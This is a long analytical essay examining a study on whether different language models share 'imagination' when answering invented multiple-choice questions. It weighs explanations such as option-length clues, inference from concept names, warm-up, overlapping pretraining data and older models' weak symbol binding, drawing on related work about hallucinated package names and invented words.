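A score near 25 percent would mean that models can learn little about the intended answer from the options alone. A score near the original would mean that the question hardly matters and that something about the intended answer makes it stand out from the other three. A score in between would show how much of the advantage over chance is possible without the question. On context questions, 55 percent would be about half of that advantage. BenchMarker's check could then show how often the models had inferred the question from the options.

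But a control that shows only the options would miss many of the clues that Zhou and colleagues noticed, such as an option that repeats a term from the question or shares part of a word with it. Of the seven nonsense items that have any text, readers can solve the one about vost from the options alone, but not the ones about the cluss or the fribbled breg. A low score would therefore rule out only clues within the options themselves.

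A trained predictor could cover both kinds. It would receive simple measurements of each option, such as its length, its tone and the words it shares with the question, and learn how much weight to give each one. The experiment has 4,420 questions of each kind, which should be enough to train a simple predictor. Researchers could train it on questions from twelve of the models and test it on questions from the thirteenth. If it scored close to 86 percent on context questions, simple clues common to different models' questions would be enough to explain the score. If it stayed near 55 percent, the result would support Zhou and colleagues' conclusion much better than testing the clues one by one.

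A successful predictor would show that the clues exist, but not that the models use them. To test that, researchers could change a clue and see whether the answers change. In an example from Balepur and colleagues, a science question asks what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that releases heat. The options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the car engine because it was the only item that doesn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced it with a gas stove, which would also be correct, the model chose the glass bottle.

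Researchers could test invented questions the same way, by lengthening a wrong option without changing its meaning or by adding the word Flibulation to all four options. If the models then matched the intended answer much less often, they must have relied on those clues. If their scores stayed the same, the clues would be there but make little difference.

If clues explained most of the scores, the models would still share habits of writing and answering test questions, though this is a much more ordinary similarity than imagining the same things. Zhou and colleagues point out that the intended answer tends to be the longest in context questions from most of the models, and they take this as a sign that the models write in similar ways.

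## Why are questions based on an invented paragraph so much easier?

When a question model writes a paragraph about its invented concept first, other models pick the intended answer 86 percent of the time instead of 54 percent. They never see the paragraph, so writing it must change either the question and its options or which option the question model marks as correct. The rise appears in all 17 subjects, from 22 points in psychology to 46 in physics.

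Zhou and colleagues suggest that a model's writing becomes more like other models' the longer it goes on. A more ordinary explanation is that the paragraph defines the concept, and a good reader can work out much of that definition from the concept's name and the wording of the question.

### Does writing more make a model easier to predict?

Zhou and colleagues call their explanation "warm-up". They propose that as a model's text grows, it drifts towards content that is also familiar to other models, because all the models drift in much the same way. A model writes a context question after it has written a whole paragraph, so its text would already have drifted. They expect "any preceding content" to help, so the subject of the earlier text shouldn't matter much.

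To test this, they asked each question model to write five questions in one reply, each about a different invented concept. They did this ten times per subject, which produced 2,210 questions for each position from first to fifth. Answer models refused later questions less often and picked the intended answer more often, but the increase was small. The chart of the results runs only from 47 to 63 percent, so accuracy on even the fifth questions stayed far below 86 percent.

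The amount of text before a question probably doesn't explain why context questions are easier. The three sample direct questions in the paper average about 55 words with their options, so the four questions before the fifth come to more than 200 words. That is probably at least as long as the single paragraph before a context question, yet the fifth questions scored lower. One obvious difference is that the text before them was about other concepts.

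The researchers also sorted the original questions by length, counting the characters in the question and its options. They divided the direct questions and the context questions separately into ten groups of 442. In both sets, longer questions had higher correctness rates and fewer refusals. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that models also warm up while writing the question itself. However, a longer question also gives the reader more information, and the groups may differ in other ways. For example, the models that write easy questions may also tend to write long ones. The five-question test avoids this last problem because every model and subject contributes equally to each position.

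Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that order and length may both correlate with many other factors, and they leave a thorough study to future work. In the preprint, they add that the length result doesn't show that longer questions cause higher scores. They still think the two trends together strongly suggest that text becomes more predictable to other models as it goes on.

Researchers can measure how predictable a model's writing is to the model itself. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) treats writing as a path through a branching tree and calculates the average number of branches at each token. If a model could effectively write T different texts of N tokens, its branching factor is

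B = T^(1/N)

A model with 1,024 likely ways to write ten tokens has a branching factor of 2. But a low branching factor wouldn't be enough to explain the high scores, because it is calculated given the earlier text, which the answer model hasn't seen. Suppose a paragraph names a blue comet as the sign of Paulasha's return. The word "comet" is then easy to predict for the model that wrote the paragraph, but this doesn't help a model that hasn't seen it.

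If warm-up made models more alike, we might also expect different models' context questions to resemble each other more than their direct questions do. Zhou and colleagues compared the questions using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and saw no obvious distinction between the two kinds. But embeddings mostly reflect a question's subject, so they could miss a subtle similarity in how models choose answers.

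### What the question gives away

When the question model writes a direct question, nothing determines the answer, so it chooses which option to mark as correct partly at random. Basing the question on an invented paragraph removes much of this randomness, because the paragraph determines the answer. This helps the answer model only if it can guess what the paragraph said. The question often repeats part of the paragraph, and the concept's name may suggest the rest.

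A reader who knows some real literary theory can answer Claude 3 Sonnet's question about "Narrative Resonance" without the invented paragraph. It asks which factor does not help a narrative "resonate deeply with readers on a subconscious level". The options are universal human experiences, archetypical themes, adherence to established literary conventions and symbolic motifs. The name suggests a theory of why stories move people, and Carl Jung's psychology, which has influenced many literary critics, links the unconscious mind with archetypes, symbols and experiences that all people share. Following literary conventions is a matter of craft, unlike the other three, and it is the intended answer.

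Llama 3 70B generated a question about what follows from "a geometric structure having high fluxionality". The word contains "flux", Isaac Newton called rates of change "fluxions", and chemists call a molecule fluxional if its atoms keep trading places, so high fluxionality should mean that something changes easily. Two of the four options describe the opposite, a structure whose curvature stays constant and one whose geometry resists changes in its surroundings. In the other two, the structure's adaptability helps it keep a stable shape, or its trajectory is likely to become chaotic. The option about adaptability fits slightly better, because structures have shapes but don't normally have trajectories. If the paragraph used the word in this sense, a reader's chance of guessing correctly rises from one in four to at least one in two.

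Sometimes the wording of a question is enough to answer it. Llama 3 8B's question about the Fractal Permeability of Quark Nodes states that this quantity is directly proportional to the square of a particle's angular momentum, then asks how the quantity relates to energy density. The intended answer is again "directly proportional".

Context questions were also easier for people. The authors' accuracy was 20 points higher on them than on direct questions, with a margin of error of about 10 points, although they noticed no difference. A drift towards what other models find familiar wouldn't obviously help people.

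A context question is in effect a reading-comprehension question without its passage, and test designers have long worried that people can answer reading-comprehension questions without reading the passage. *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension* (2022) found that computer systems could answer some of them accurately and confidently this way, partly because the wrong options were poor.

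*Automatic Generation and Evaluation of Reading Comprehension Test Items* (2024) measures a question's "guessability" by how often people answer it correctly without the text, and its "answerability" by how often they do so with the text. Both were overestimated when GPT-4 answered in place of people. The 86 percent for context questions is their guessability for models. Zhou and colleagues did not show the answer models the paragraph, so they did not measure answerability. Measuring it would be useful because some intended answers may not follow from the paragraph.

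### Do different models read an invented name the same way?

A name helps only if the answer model interprets it roughly as the question model did. People often agree on what new compounds mean. In experiments by Levin and colleagues (2019), they were highly consistent in interpreting phrases such as "stew skillet" and "swamp squash". They usually took the first word to indicate how a man-made object is made or used, or an essential property of a natural thing.

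In *Systematicity in GPT-3's Interpretation of Novel English Noun Compounds*, Li, Carlson and Potts (2022) asked the older model GPT-3 to explain 38 of these compounds. They classified the relationship between the two words in each explanation, and the results had a correlation as high as 0.93 with people's. They then replaced the familiar words with the strings "gmtomflxri" and "putrlv" and defined each string in the instruction, for example as a tropical yellow fruit and a piece of furniture. The correlation fell to 0.105, and GPT-3 sometimes confused which word was the main one. They concluded that GPT-3 might rely on patterns in how people use particular words rather than on an understanding of objects and natural things. Such patterns would be enough to interpret "Narrative Resonance".

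Models can probably do more than copy the nearest familiar phrase. *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?* (2025) considers questions such as whether a counterfeit scarf is still a scarf. The best language model did better on new combinations than a method based on analogies with known phrases, which suggests that the model combines the meanings of the adjective and the noun.

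These studies compare models with people. In *Iconicity in Large Language Models*, Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing whether one developer's model can understand words invented by another's. They asked GPT-4 to invent words for 68 meanings in the language of a fictional tribe, making each word's sound suggest its meaning. GPT-4 chose "looana" for movement and "luhoomi" for intangible. In new sessions, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to match two invented words with two real ones, a task that random guessing would get right half the time.

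GPT-4 scored 75 percent on words it had invented in response to Czech instructions and 80 percent on words from German instructions. Claude scored 78 and 82 percent, and the difference between the models was not statistically significant. Czech and German speakers scored between 66 and 73 percent. As in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, a model from another company did about as well as the one that had invented the material.

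GPT-4 also gave different reasons for guessing a word's meaning than for inventing the word. When inventing a word, it often assigned a meaning to each part, but when guessing, it often mentioned the word's length, which was the strongest measured clue for both models. Two models can therefore reach the same meaning by different steps. But GPT-4 was told to make these words easy to guess, and Zhou and colleagues gave their question models no such instruction.

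Names without familiar parts are much less helpful. In *Pseudowords as probes*, Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two made-up, Italian-looking words was closer in meaning to a real one, for example whether "enfi" or "mavinchi" was closer to the Italian word for alcoholism. The models matched individual Italian speakers' choices only 49 to 59 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent. The models agreed with speakers slightly more often when matching one made-up word with one of two real words, and four of the five beat chance with at least one version of the instructions.

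People often disagreed about these words too, typically splitting about 70 to 30, so no model could have matched their answers much more than 70 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues tentatively suggest that part of the difficulty comes from how models divide words into tokens. GPT-4 omni divides "mesetta" into "mes" and "etta", a real Italian ending for small things, but it divides "silargloipe" into four pieces that aren't meaningful parts of Italian words. The study didn't measure whether the models agreed with each other.

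A reader can therefore probably infer very little from a name like Paulasha, but a lot from one like Narrative Resonance. Models also seem more likely to interpret a name when the question assumes that the concept exists. *PhantomBench* makes up terms from parts of real ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry", along with names of events and other entities. Six models gave an answer 33 percent of the time when asked what such a thing meant, but only 16 percent when asked whether it existed. The benchmark doesn't show whether the models gave the same meaning.

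### Questions about invented stories

Zhou and colleagues came closest to separating the two explanations when they repeated their experiment with fiction. For a context question, the model wrote a story of three to five paragraphs with "lots of details", then asked about one of those details. For a direct question, the model imagined a story and asked about a detail without writing the story out. The ten topics included friendship, an ancient empire and a childhood in poverty. Each model wrote 20 questions of each kind per topic, for a total of 2,600 of each kind across all models.

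A story is a longer warm-up than a paragraph, but its details are harder to infer. For example, Claude 3 Haiku generated a question about which technology a character uses to track a missing loved one. A reader can probably rule out the warp field generator, but can't tell without the story whether the character used drones or a holographic surveillance system.

Scores rose only from 54 percent on direct story questions to 58 percent on context ones. The table gives the average correctness rate, in percent, on each question model's questions about textbook concepts and stories:

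| Question model | Concept, direct | Concept, context | Story, direct | Story, context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 54 | 95 | 55 | 67 |
| GPT-4 | 57 | 90 | 57 | 66 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57 | 90 | 52 | 60 |
| GPT-4 omni | 53 | 91 | 48 | 45 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 51 | 84 | 66 | 58 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 50 | 88 | 47 | 49 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 53 | 89 | 49 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47 | 85 | 52 | 50 |
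| Mistral 7B | 56 | 80 | 64 | 61 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 58 | 83 | 58 | 62 |
| Mistral Large | 66 | 92 | 50 | 60 |
| Llama 3 8B | 50 | 79 | 48 | 52 |
| Llama 3 70B | 45 | 76 | 54 | 52 |
| Mean | 54 | 86 | 54 | 58 |

Writing a textbook paragraph first made every model's questions at least 24 points easier. Writing a story first made the questions easier for eight models and harder for five. Each model's story result is based on only 200 questions, so most of the individual changes could be chance, but the average rise of 4 points is probably real.

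Refusals make that small rise look larger than it is. GPT-4 answered only a third of the direct story questions, Claude 3 Opus a fifth, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 58 percent. The other ten models answered about 90 percent or more, and their average rose only from 52 to 55 percent.

Stories helped only about an eighth as much as paragraphs, though they should have helped at least as much if the amount of earlier text were the main cause. A story determines the answer, as a paragraph does, but that is evidently not enough, and a reader must also be able to infer the answer.

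A simple calculation shows how large the difference is. Suppose that a share g of context questions give their answer away completely and that the rest are as hard as direct questions. The expected score is then

g + (1 − g) × 0.54

A score of 86 percent requires g to be about 70 percent, while a score of 58 percent requires g to be 9 percent. These shares are only illustrative, because real questions, like the one about fluxionality, usually give away part of the answer rather than all or none of it.

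The small rise for stories may also come from inference. GPT-4 omni, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B each gained about 6 points, while GPT-3.5 gained nothing and Llama 3 8B gained 2. We would expect this pattern if the stories contained weak clues that stronger models could use better, although the differences are small.

The experiment doesn't rule out warm-up entirely. Textbook writing might make models respond more alike and creative writing less alike, in which case the kind of text would matter more than its length. The instructions also differed, since concept questions had to be hard and answerable from the paragraph, while story questions only had to ask about a detail. Option length was a strong clue in context questions about concepts, but Zhou and colleagues don't report how often the intended answer was the longest option in story questions.

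A cleaner test would have a model write a paragraph about one concept and then a question about an unrelated one. The model would write just as much before the question, but the definition would be of no use. To find out how much the names contribute, researchers could replace names like "Narrative Resonance" with meaningless words in the finished questions and see how far the scores fall.

Inference from a definition can't explain why direct story questions reach 54 percent, because no story has been written for them. The question model can mark whichever option best suits such a story as correct, and other models may pick the same option. One question written by Mixtral 8x7B was which character reveals a hidden identity before the climax. The options were a wise old mentor, a long-lost sibling, a jealous rival and an unsuspecting friend, and the intended answer was the long-lost sibling,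 a familiar plot twist. Another question was what message Sarah found hidden in an antique locket, and the intended answer was a secret code. The recurring names in model-written stories are another sign that models share such habits.

Models also agree on other choices that have no correct answer. In *Cards Against LLMs* (2026), a study of humour, models chose the funniest card in each round of a game. Pairs of models picked the same card in 21 to 45 percent of rounds, but models matched people's choices in only 13 to 18 percent. Similar shared tastes could produce many matches on direct story questions.

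Once a model has written a full story, the answer depends on what happened in it, and the character with the hidden identity may turn out to be the mentor after all. This makes the answer less random but also less conventional. These two effects could largely cancel out, which would explain why writing the story first made so little difference.

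## Do models still agree when there are no options to choose from?

When a model has to pick one of four options, even a slight preference for the intended answer is enough for it to pick that answer. Suppose we asked a model which omen announces Paulasha's return, without giving it any options. It might say a blue comet, the intended answer, 4 times in 100, each of the other three options 2 times in 100, and something else the remaining 90 times. If it saw the four options, it would probably rank the comet first and, at temperature 0, choose it every time.

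A match between free answers is much better evidence that two models imagine the same things than a match between multiple-choice answers. It is also harder to measure, because two answers can mean the same thing in different words.

Scores should drop somewhat without options even when the questions have real answers. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compares chatbots' accuracy on news questions with and without options. Without options, accuracy was an average of 11 points lower for Gemini 3 Pro and 21 points lower for the weaker GPT-4o mini.

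### The invented questions without their options

Zhou and colleagues removed the options from their invented questions and had the four GPT models answer in their own words. GPT-4 omni then graded the replies. Its instruction was to act as an impartial teacher, and it saw the question, the four options, the intended answer and the reply. It gave each reply a score from 0 to 100:

- 100 if the reply was essentially the same as the intended answer, and less if it deviated
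- 50 if the reply was essentially the same as one of the wrong options, and again less if it deviated
- close to 0 if the reply was very different from all four options

A reply that called the concept fictional counted as a refusal and got no score. The models answered 86 percent of direct questions and 95 percent of context questions, with average scores of about 40 and 61.

Zhou and colleagues give credit for matching a wrong option because the answer model has still thought of something that the question model also thought of. This is reasonable, but it means that a score of 40 doesn't mean 40 percent agreement. If a is the share of replies that match the intended answer, b is the share that match a wrong option, and we ignore partial matches, the average score is

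100a + 50b

Very different results can produce the same average. The last column of the table shows what would happen if the grader scored the same replies again with a randomly chosen wrong option marked as the intended answer:

| Match the intended answer | Match a wrong option | Match no option | Average score | Score with a wrong option marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0% | 60% | 40 | 20 |
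| 20% | 40% | 40% | 40 | 37 |
| 0% | 80% | 20% | 40 | 53 |
| 25% | 75% | 0% | 62.5 | 62.5 |

The last row describes a model whose replies always match one of the options but show no preference for the intended one. It would score 62.5, more than the GPT models scored on either kind of question. But a model with no such preference could score 61 on context questions only if 98 percent of its free replies matched an option, which is unlikely. It could score 40 on direct questions if just 64 percent matched, which is harder to rule out.

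For context questions, the average of 61 means that at least 22 percent of the replies were close to the intended answer, because only close replies can score above 50. At most 61 percent can have received full marks. For direct questions, the share with full marks could be from 0 to 40 percent.

With options, the same four models matched the intended answer on 54 percent of direct questions and 87 percent of context questions. They would have scored 77 and 93.5 if each miss had earned 50 points, as in the free-response test. The fall to 40 and 61 in that test is therefore larger than it looks from the percentages.

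Some of that fall may be because the questions make less sense without their options. Four of the six sample questions in the main experiment ask "which of the following" is true. Claude 3 Sonnet's question is about what does not help a story resonate with readers. Without the options, bad spelling would be a good answer, but it would score close to 0.

### What the free-response test lacks

Both averages are significantly above 0, as Zhou and colleagues point out, but 0 is the wrong baseline because a sensible reply will sometimes resemble one of the options even if the two models have nothing special in common. For example, the options for Llama 3 8B's question about quark nodes are that one quantity is directly proportional to another, independent of it, inversely proportional to it, or inversely proportional to its square. Almost any reply would match one of these and score at least 50.

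A better baseline would be to mark a wrong option as the intended answer and grade the replies again, as in the last column of the table. If the average on direct questions fell from 40 to about 20, the models would have been matching the intended answer in particular. If it hardly changed, they would mostly have been producing the same range of answers as the question model.

Another weakness is that the grader, GPT-4 omni, also wrote some of the questions and replies, so it might favour its own phrasing. The scores show no obvious sign of this, since its replies averaged 41 on direct questions and 63 on context questions, while GPT-4 Turbo's averaged 42 and 62. But all four answer models come from OpenAI, and a grader that was lenient towards their shared style would raise all their scores. Zhou and colleagues don't report checking the grades against those given by a person or another developer's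 model.

The scores also varied with which model wrote the question. The GPT models averaged 56 on Mistral Large's direct questions, which were also the easiest with options, and 29 on GPT-4 omni's. They averaged 34 on direct questions by OpenAI's models, compared with 43 on those by other developers' models. With options, they had done slightly better on OpenAI's questions (56 percent against 53). OpenAI's models may write more open-ended questions, like the one about Paulasha, but sharing a developer wasn't enough to make free answers match. Each model still had an advantage of about 3 points on its own direct questions, after adjusting for how well it answered and how easy its questions were.

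### Do similar answers contain the same idea?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used embeddings to compare models' free answers. They gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a product description, and collected 50 replies to each request from every model. The average similarity between two different models' replies ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 is the maximum. Replies to randomly chosen requests had a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2.

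That comparison overstates how alike the models are, because two replies to the same request will share a topic and a format even if their ideas differ. Jiang and colleagues describe the random pairs as a reference for the scale rather than a matched baseline. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of replies that answered the same request with different ideas. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of them exceeded 0.8, the original study's main threshold for convergence. Jiang and colleagues' same-request pairs exceeded that threshold two to three times as often, so shared topic and format don't explain all of the similarity.

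Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had another model label what each reply compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of the 750 replies. Some replies gave several metaphors, but 85 percent of the 617 that gave only one used a river. Two of those 617 replies drawn at random would both use a river about 72 percent of the time (0.85 × 0.85).

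So models can agree very often without options when there is an obvious answer. Comparing time to a river is an old and common metaphor, and time was one of the least diverse of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. But questions about the omens of the Zorban faith have no such standard answer.

### Invented names that match exactly

Names of software packages are easier to compare, because two names are either identical or not. A package is a bundle of ready-made code that programmers install by name. When a model recommends a package that doesn't exist, it has made up the name without being asked to and without a list to choose from.

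*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* measures how often five models invent the same package names. The models are Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Each received about 40,000 programming requests, half for Python and half for JavaScript. The requests come from *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024). About half are questions from the forum Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the rest. A name counts as invented if the official package registry had no such package when the model suggested it. The five models produced 2,282 different invented names.

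The study's measure of overlap is called the Jaccard index. For two sets of names A and B, it is the number in both divided by the number in either:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose two models invent 10 names each and 4 of the names are the same. Together they have produced 16 different names, so the index J is 4/16, or 0.25, although each model shares 40 percent of its names with the other. When both models invent the same number of names, the share of each model's names that the other also invented is 2J/(1 + J).

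The average index of 0.219 would therefore mean that about 36 percent of the names one model invented were also invented by the other. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, the pair with the highest index (0.342), invented an average of about 675 names each and shared 344, or roughly half.

The index counts each name once, however often a model suggests it. All five models invented the same 104 names, less than 5 percent of the total. But those names account for 42 percent of the times a model suggested an invented package (2,699 of 6,363). Models therefore agree much more on the names they invent often than on the rare ones.

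Of these 104 names, 54 differ by a single character from a registered package. Others apply a naming convention where it doesn't hold. For example, programs that use Ember, a JavaScript framework, refer to parts of it by names such as @ember/service, and models recommend installing these parts as if they were separate packages. Tutorials that call a package by an informal name could also lead several models to the same mistake.

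### Invented Rust packages

Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026), in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, ran a similar test for Rust, a programming language whose packages are called crates. They gave 2,794 programming tasks to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Opus, Qwen2.5-Coder, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and OpenCoder. Of the tasks, 1,001 came from Stack Overflow and 793 from the documentation of real projects, and a model wrote the other 1,000 from descriptions of existing crates. About 22 percent of the crates in the models' programs didn't exist.

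Zheng and colleagues divided the nonexistent crates into those that shared a name with a real module (a named part inside a crate) and the rest. For example, "thread" is a module in Rust's standard library, but models referred to it as if it were a crate. Among the module names, 55 percent came from at least two models, compared with 25 percent of the other names. The table compares the results with those for Python and JavaScript. Its last column assumes that both models in a pair invent the same number of names.

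| Kind of name | Average Jaccard index | Highest Jaccard index | Average share of a model's names that the other also invents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python and JavaScript packages | 0.22 | 0.34 | 36% |
| Rust modules mistaken for crates | 0.44 | 0.50 | 61% |
| Other nonexistent Rust crates | 0.16 | 0.21 | 28% |

The high figure for modules is weak evidence of shared imagination, because the models didn't make these names up. They learned real names and used them in the wrong place. The other names are closer to inventions, and the models overlap much less on them. Even these names are rarely entirely new, since 86 percent of their occurrences were within five single-character edits of a real crate's name. For example, one model wrote "httpresponse", while the real crate is "http-response".

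### How often does a model repeat its own inventions?

Models often don't repeat their own invented names. IT Brew's *why software developers need to watch out for package hallucinations* (2025) reports that when Spracklen's team reran 500 requests that had produced invented packages, only 43 percent of the names came back in all ten attempts. This makes an overlap of 0.2 between two models more impressive than it would be if each model always invented the same names, since the two could then in principle match perfectly.

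Models differ widely in how often they invent the same name when a request is repeated. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Skills That Don't Exist*, asked models to recommend "skills", downloadable sets of instructions for AI agents. They made each of 500 requests ten times and counted how often a model gave its most common invented name. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave it 7.8 times out of 10 on average, but models with downloadable weights gave it only 1.5 to 2 times.

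Different models also sometimes invented the same skill. Six of them came up with "classification-model-builder". But a request for help building a classification model already contains most of that name, so the models may have been paraphrasing the same request in the same way.

Exact matching can also miss agreement. At different temperatures, GLM-4.5 recommended "retellai-troubleshooting", "retellai-troubleshooter" and "retellai-debug" for the same purpose. These count as three different inventions, though a person would consider them one idea.

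Models agree even less on longer inventions, such as the titles of papers that don't exist. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for academic references in four fields and looked up the results in three databases. When only one model gave a title, it matched a real publication 16.5 percent of the time. This rose to 87 percent when two models gave the same title, and 96 percent when three or more did. Models therefore invent many titles but rarely the same one, so Naser suggests using agreement between models to check whether a reference is real.

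A model rarely invents the same reference twice. *GhostCite* (2026) measures how stable a model's references are over repeated runs. Average stability was at most 0.23 for invented references, compared with up to 0.58 for real ones. Two models are unlikely to agree on inventions that neither repeats. Even when a model does repeat an invention, other models may not share it. *The Ghost Couple* (2026) finds a different set of default character names in each model family.

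### Why 0.2 is both a lot and a little

When models have no options to choose from, how much they agree depends heavily on what they have to invent. Agreement is high for a metaphor about time, moderate for package names and very low for the titles of academic papers. The free-response test probably falls in between, but its scoring makes it impossible to say exactly where.

An overlap of 0.2 between package names is far more than chance would produce. If two models each picked 675 names at random from 100,000 plausible ones, they would share about 5 (675 × 675 / 100,000), for a Jaccard index of 0.003. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini shared 344 names, which would be expected by chance only if they were picking from about 1,300 plausible names. The real chance level is unknown, because the requests suggest some names and rule out many others, but it is unlikely to be close to 0.2.

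The Jaccard index and the much higher 86 percent for context questions measure different things. The Jaccard index compares everything two models invented over thousands of requests, so even a name they share may come from different requests. The 86 percent is a correctness rate, which measures how often a model picks the correct answer when it is among the options.

Two models with the same preferences can agree rarely when they answer freely but often when they choose from options. Suppose two models are each asked to name an omen freely. Both give the same favourite name 40 percent of the time and each of the same 60 other names 1 percent of the time. They agree about 17 percent of the time, nearly always on the favourite (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16).

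Now suppose that the first model writes a multiple-choice question. It picks the intended answer in the same way and fills the other three options with less likely names. In 40 percent of questions the intended answer is the favourite, and the second model always chooses it. In the other 60 percent the second model has no preference and is right a quarter of the time. Its expected correctness rate is

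0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 55%

That is about what the models scored on direct questions, although these two models would agree on only one free answer in six.

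## Does overlapping pretraining data explain the agreement?

Two models could prefer the same answers because they learned from the same text. Zhou and colleagues believe this is the biggest cause of shared imagination. Developers use many of the same sources, including Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), GitHub (where programmers store code), Project Gutenberg (a library of old books) and Wikipedia. Recent pretraining datasets contain around 10 trillion tokens, and assembling that much text requires including a large part of the public web.

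The main evidence for this explanation is a comparison with older models, which learned from much less text and did little better than chance. But those models also did little better than chance on real multiple-choice questions.

### Older models and base models

Zhou and colleagues gave their invented questions to five older models. Two were BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in missing words, and GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model. The other three were GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, released in 2021 and 2022 by EleutherAI, a research group that publishes its models. The researchers also tested the base and post-trained versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B.

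Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers simply showed each model the question and its lettered options. They then compared the probabilities that the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D. A model can't refuse in this test, so the correctness rates cover every question:

| Model | Parameters | Direct | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.3 billion | 23% | 24% |
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 24% | 25% |
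| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 25% | 25% |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 27% | 30% |
| GPT-NeoX | 20 billion | 26% | 29% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 7 billion | 48% | 82% |
| Mistral 7B, post-trained | 7 billion | 50% | 81% |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 8 billion | 48% | 82% |
| Llama 3 8B, post-trained | 8 billion | 50% | 84% |

With 4,420 questions of each kind, the margin of error is about 1.5 points. GPT-J and GPT-NeoX therefore probably beat chance on context questions, but only by 4 or 5 points, while the two newer base models beat it by 57.

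Size alone can't explain the difference, because GPT-NeoX has more than twice as many parameters as Llama 3 8B. An answer model doesn't need post-training, since the base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B did about as well as their post-trained versions. However, post-trained models wrote all the questions, so post-training could still affect which questions models write and which options they mark.

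The base models' scores also suggest that a company's pretraining has some effect of its own. On direct questions from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, the base versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B averaged 46 and 45 percent. On questions from the three Mistral models, Llama averaged 52 percent and Mistral 58. Llama had no comparable advantage on questions from Llama models.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that GPT-NeoX did badly because its training collection, the Pile, was too small. The Pile contains about 240 billion tokens, roughly a fortieth of a modern collection. But *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) lists Common Crawl, GitHub, Project Gutenberg and Wikipedia among the Pile's 22 sources, the same four that Zhou and colleagues name as common to modern models. Shared sources are therefore not enough to explain the agreement. The explanation has to depend on the amount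 of text or on something that newer collections have added, such as text written by other models.

GPT-J and GPT-NeoX were both trained on the Pile, so they would be a good test of whether shared data explains the agreement. If it does, each should be able to answer the other's questions about invented concepts, even if neither can answer Claude's. But Zhou and colleagues used them only to answer questions written by the thirteen newer models.

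### Could the older models answer any multiple-choice question?

To answer a multiple-choice question with a letter, a model has to find the right option and then link it to its letter, as *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) explains. A model that can't do the second step will score about 25 percent even if it strongly prefers the intended answer.

Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, call this skill symbol binding. In one of their examples, GPT-3 chose A when the options were (A) pizza, (B) lollipop and (C) French beans, and still chose A after they swapped pizza and French beans.

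Robinson and colleagues measured the skill by asking each question with its options in every possible order and counting how often the model chose its most common answer. Four options have 24 possible orders, and each option comes first in six of them. A model that always chose A would therefore score 25 percent, and GPT-2 scored close to that.

Even GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored about half as high as Codex and the largest InstructGPT, two models that OpenAI made by training GPT-3 further. When the models answered with letters on OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, GPT-3 scored 41 percent and Codex scored 83 percent. GPT-3 scored 57 percent when the researchers ignored the letters and compared the probabilities it assigned to the text of each option.

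In *Anchored Answers*, Li and Gao (2024) gave GPT-2 XL, the version Zhou and colleagues used, questions from the school science test ARC where the correct answer was not A. The model chose A on 70 percent of them. GPT-2 models could do some simple tasks in ordinary text, such as working out which of two people a sentence refers to, but failed the same tasks when Li and Gao turned them into multiple-choice questions.

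New models can still have this problem. In *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026), an experimental model called Cloe answered A to 13,852 of MMLU's 14,042 questions and scored 23 percent. The researchers then stopped using letters and compared the probabilities of the options' text.

GPT-J and GPT-NeoX were near chance on real questions too. When Black and colleagues tested them on MMLU's 57 subjects without sample questions, the models averaged about 27 and 28.5 percent, almost the same as their 30 and 29 percent on invented context questions. By contrast, *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) reports that base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B both scored about 79 percent when answering ARC's harder questions with letters. They scored 82 percent on invented context questions.

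GPT-J and GPT-NeoX had learned some science. They scored 67 and 72 percent on ARC's easier questions, probably because Black and colleagues used the common method of comparing the options' text. The questions were also easier than MMLU's, so the format doesn't explain the whole difference in scores. But we can learn very little about shared imagination from a model's failure on invented multiple-choice questions if it can barely answer real ones.

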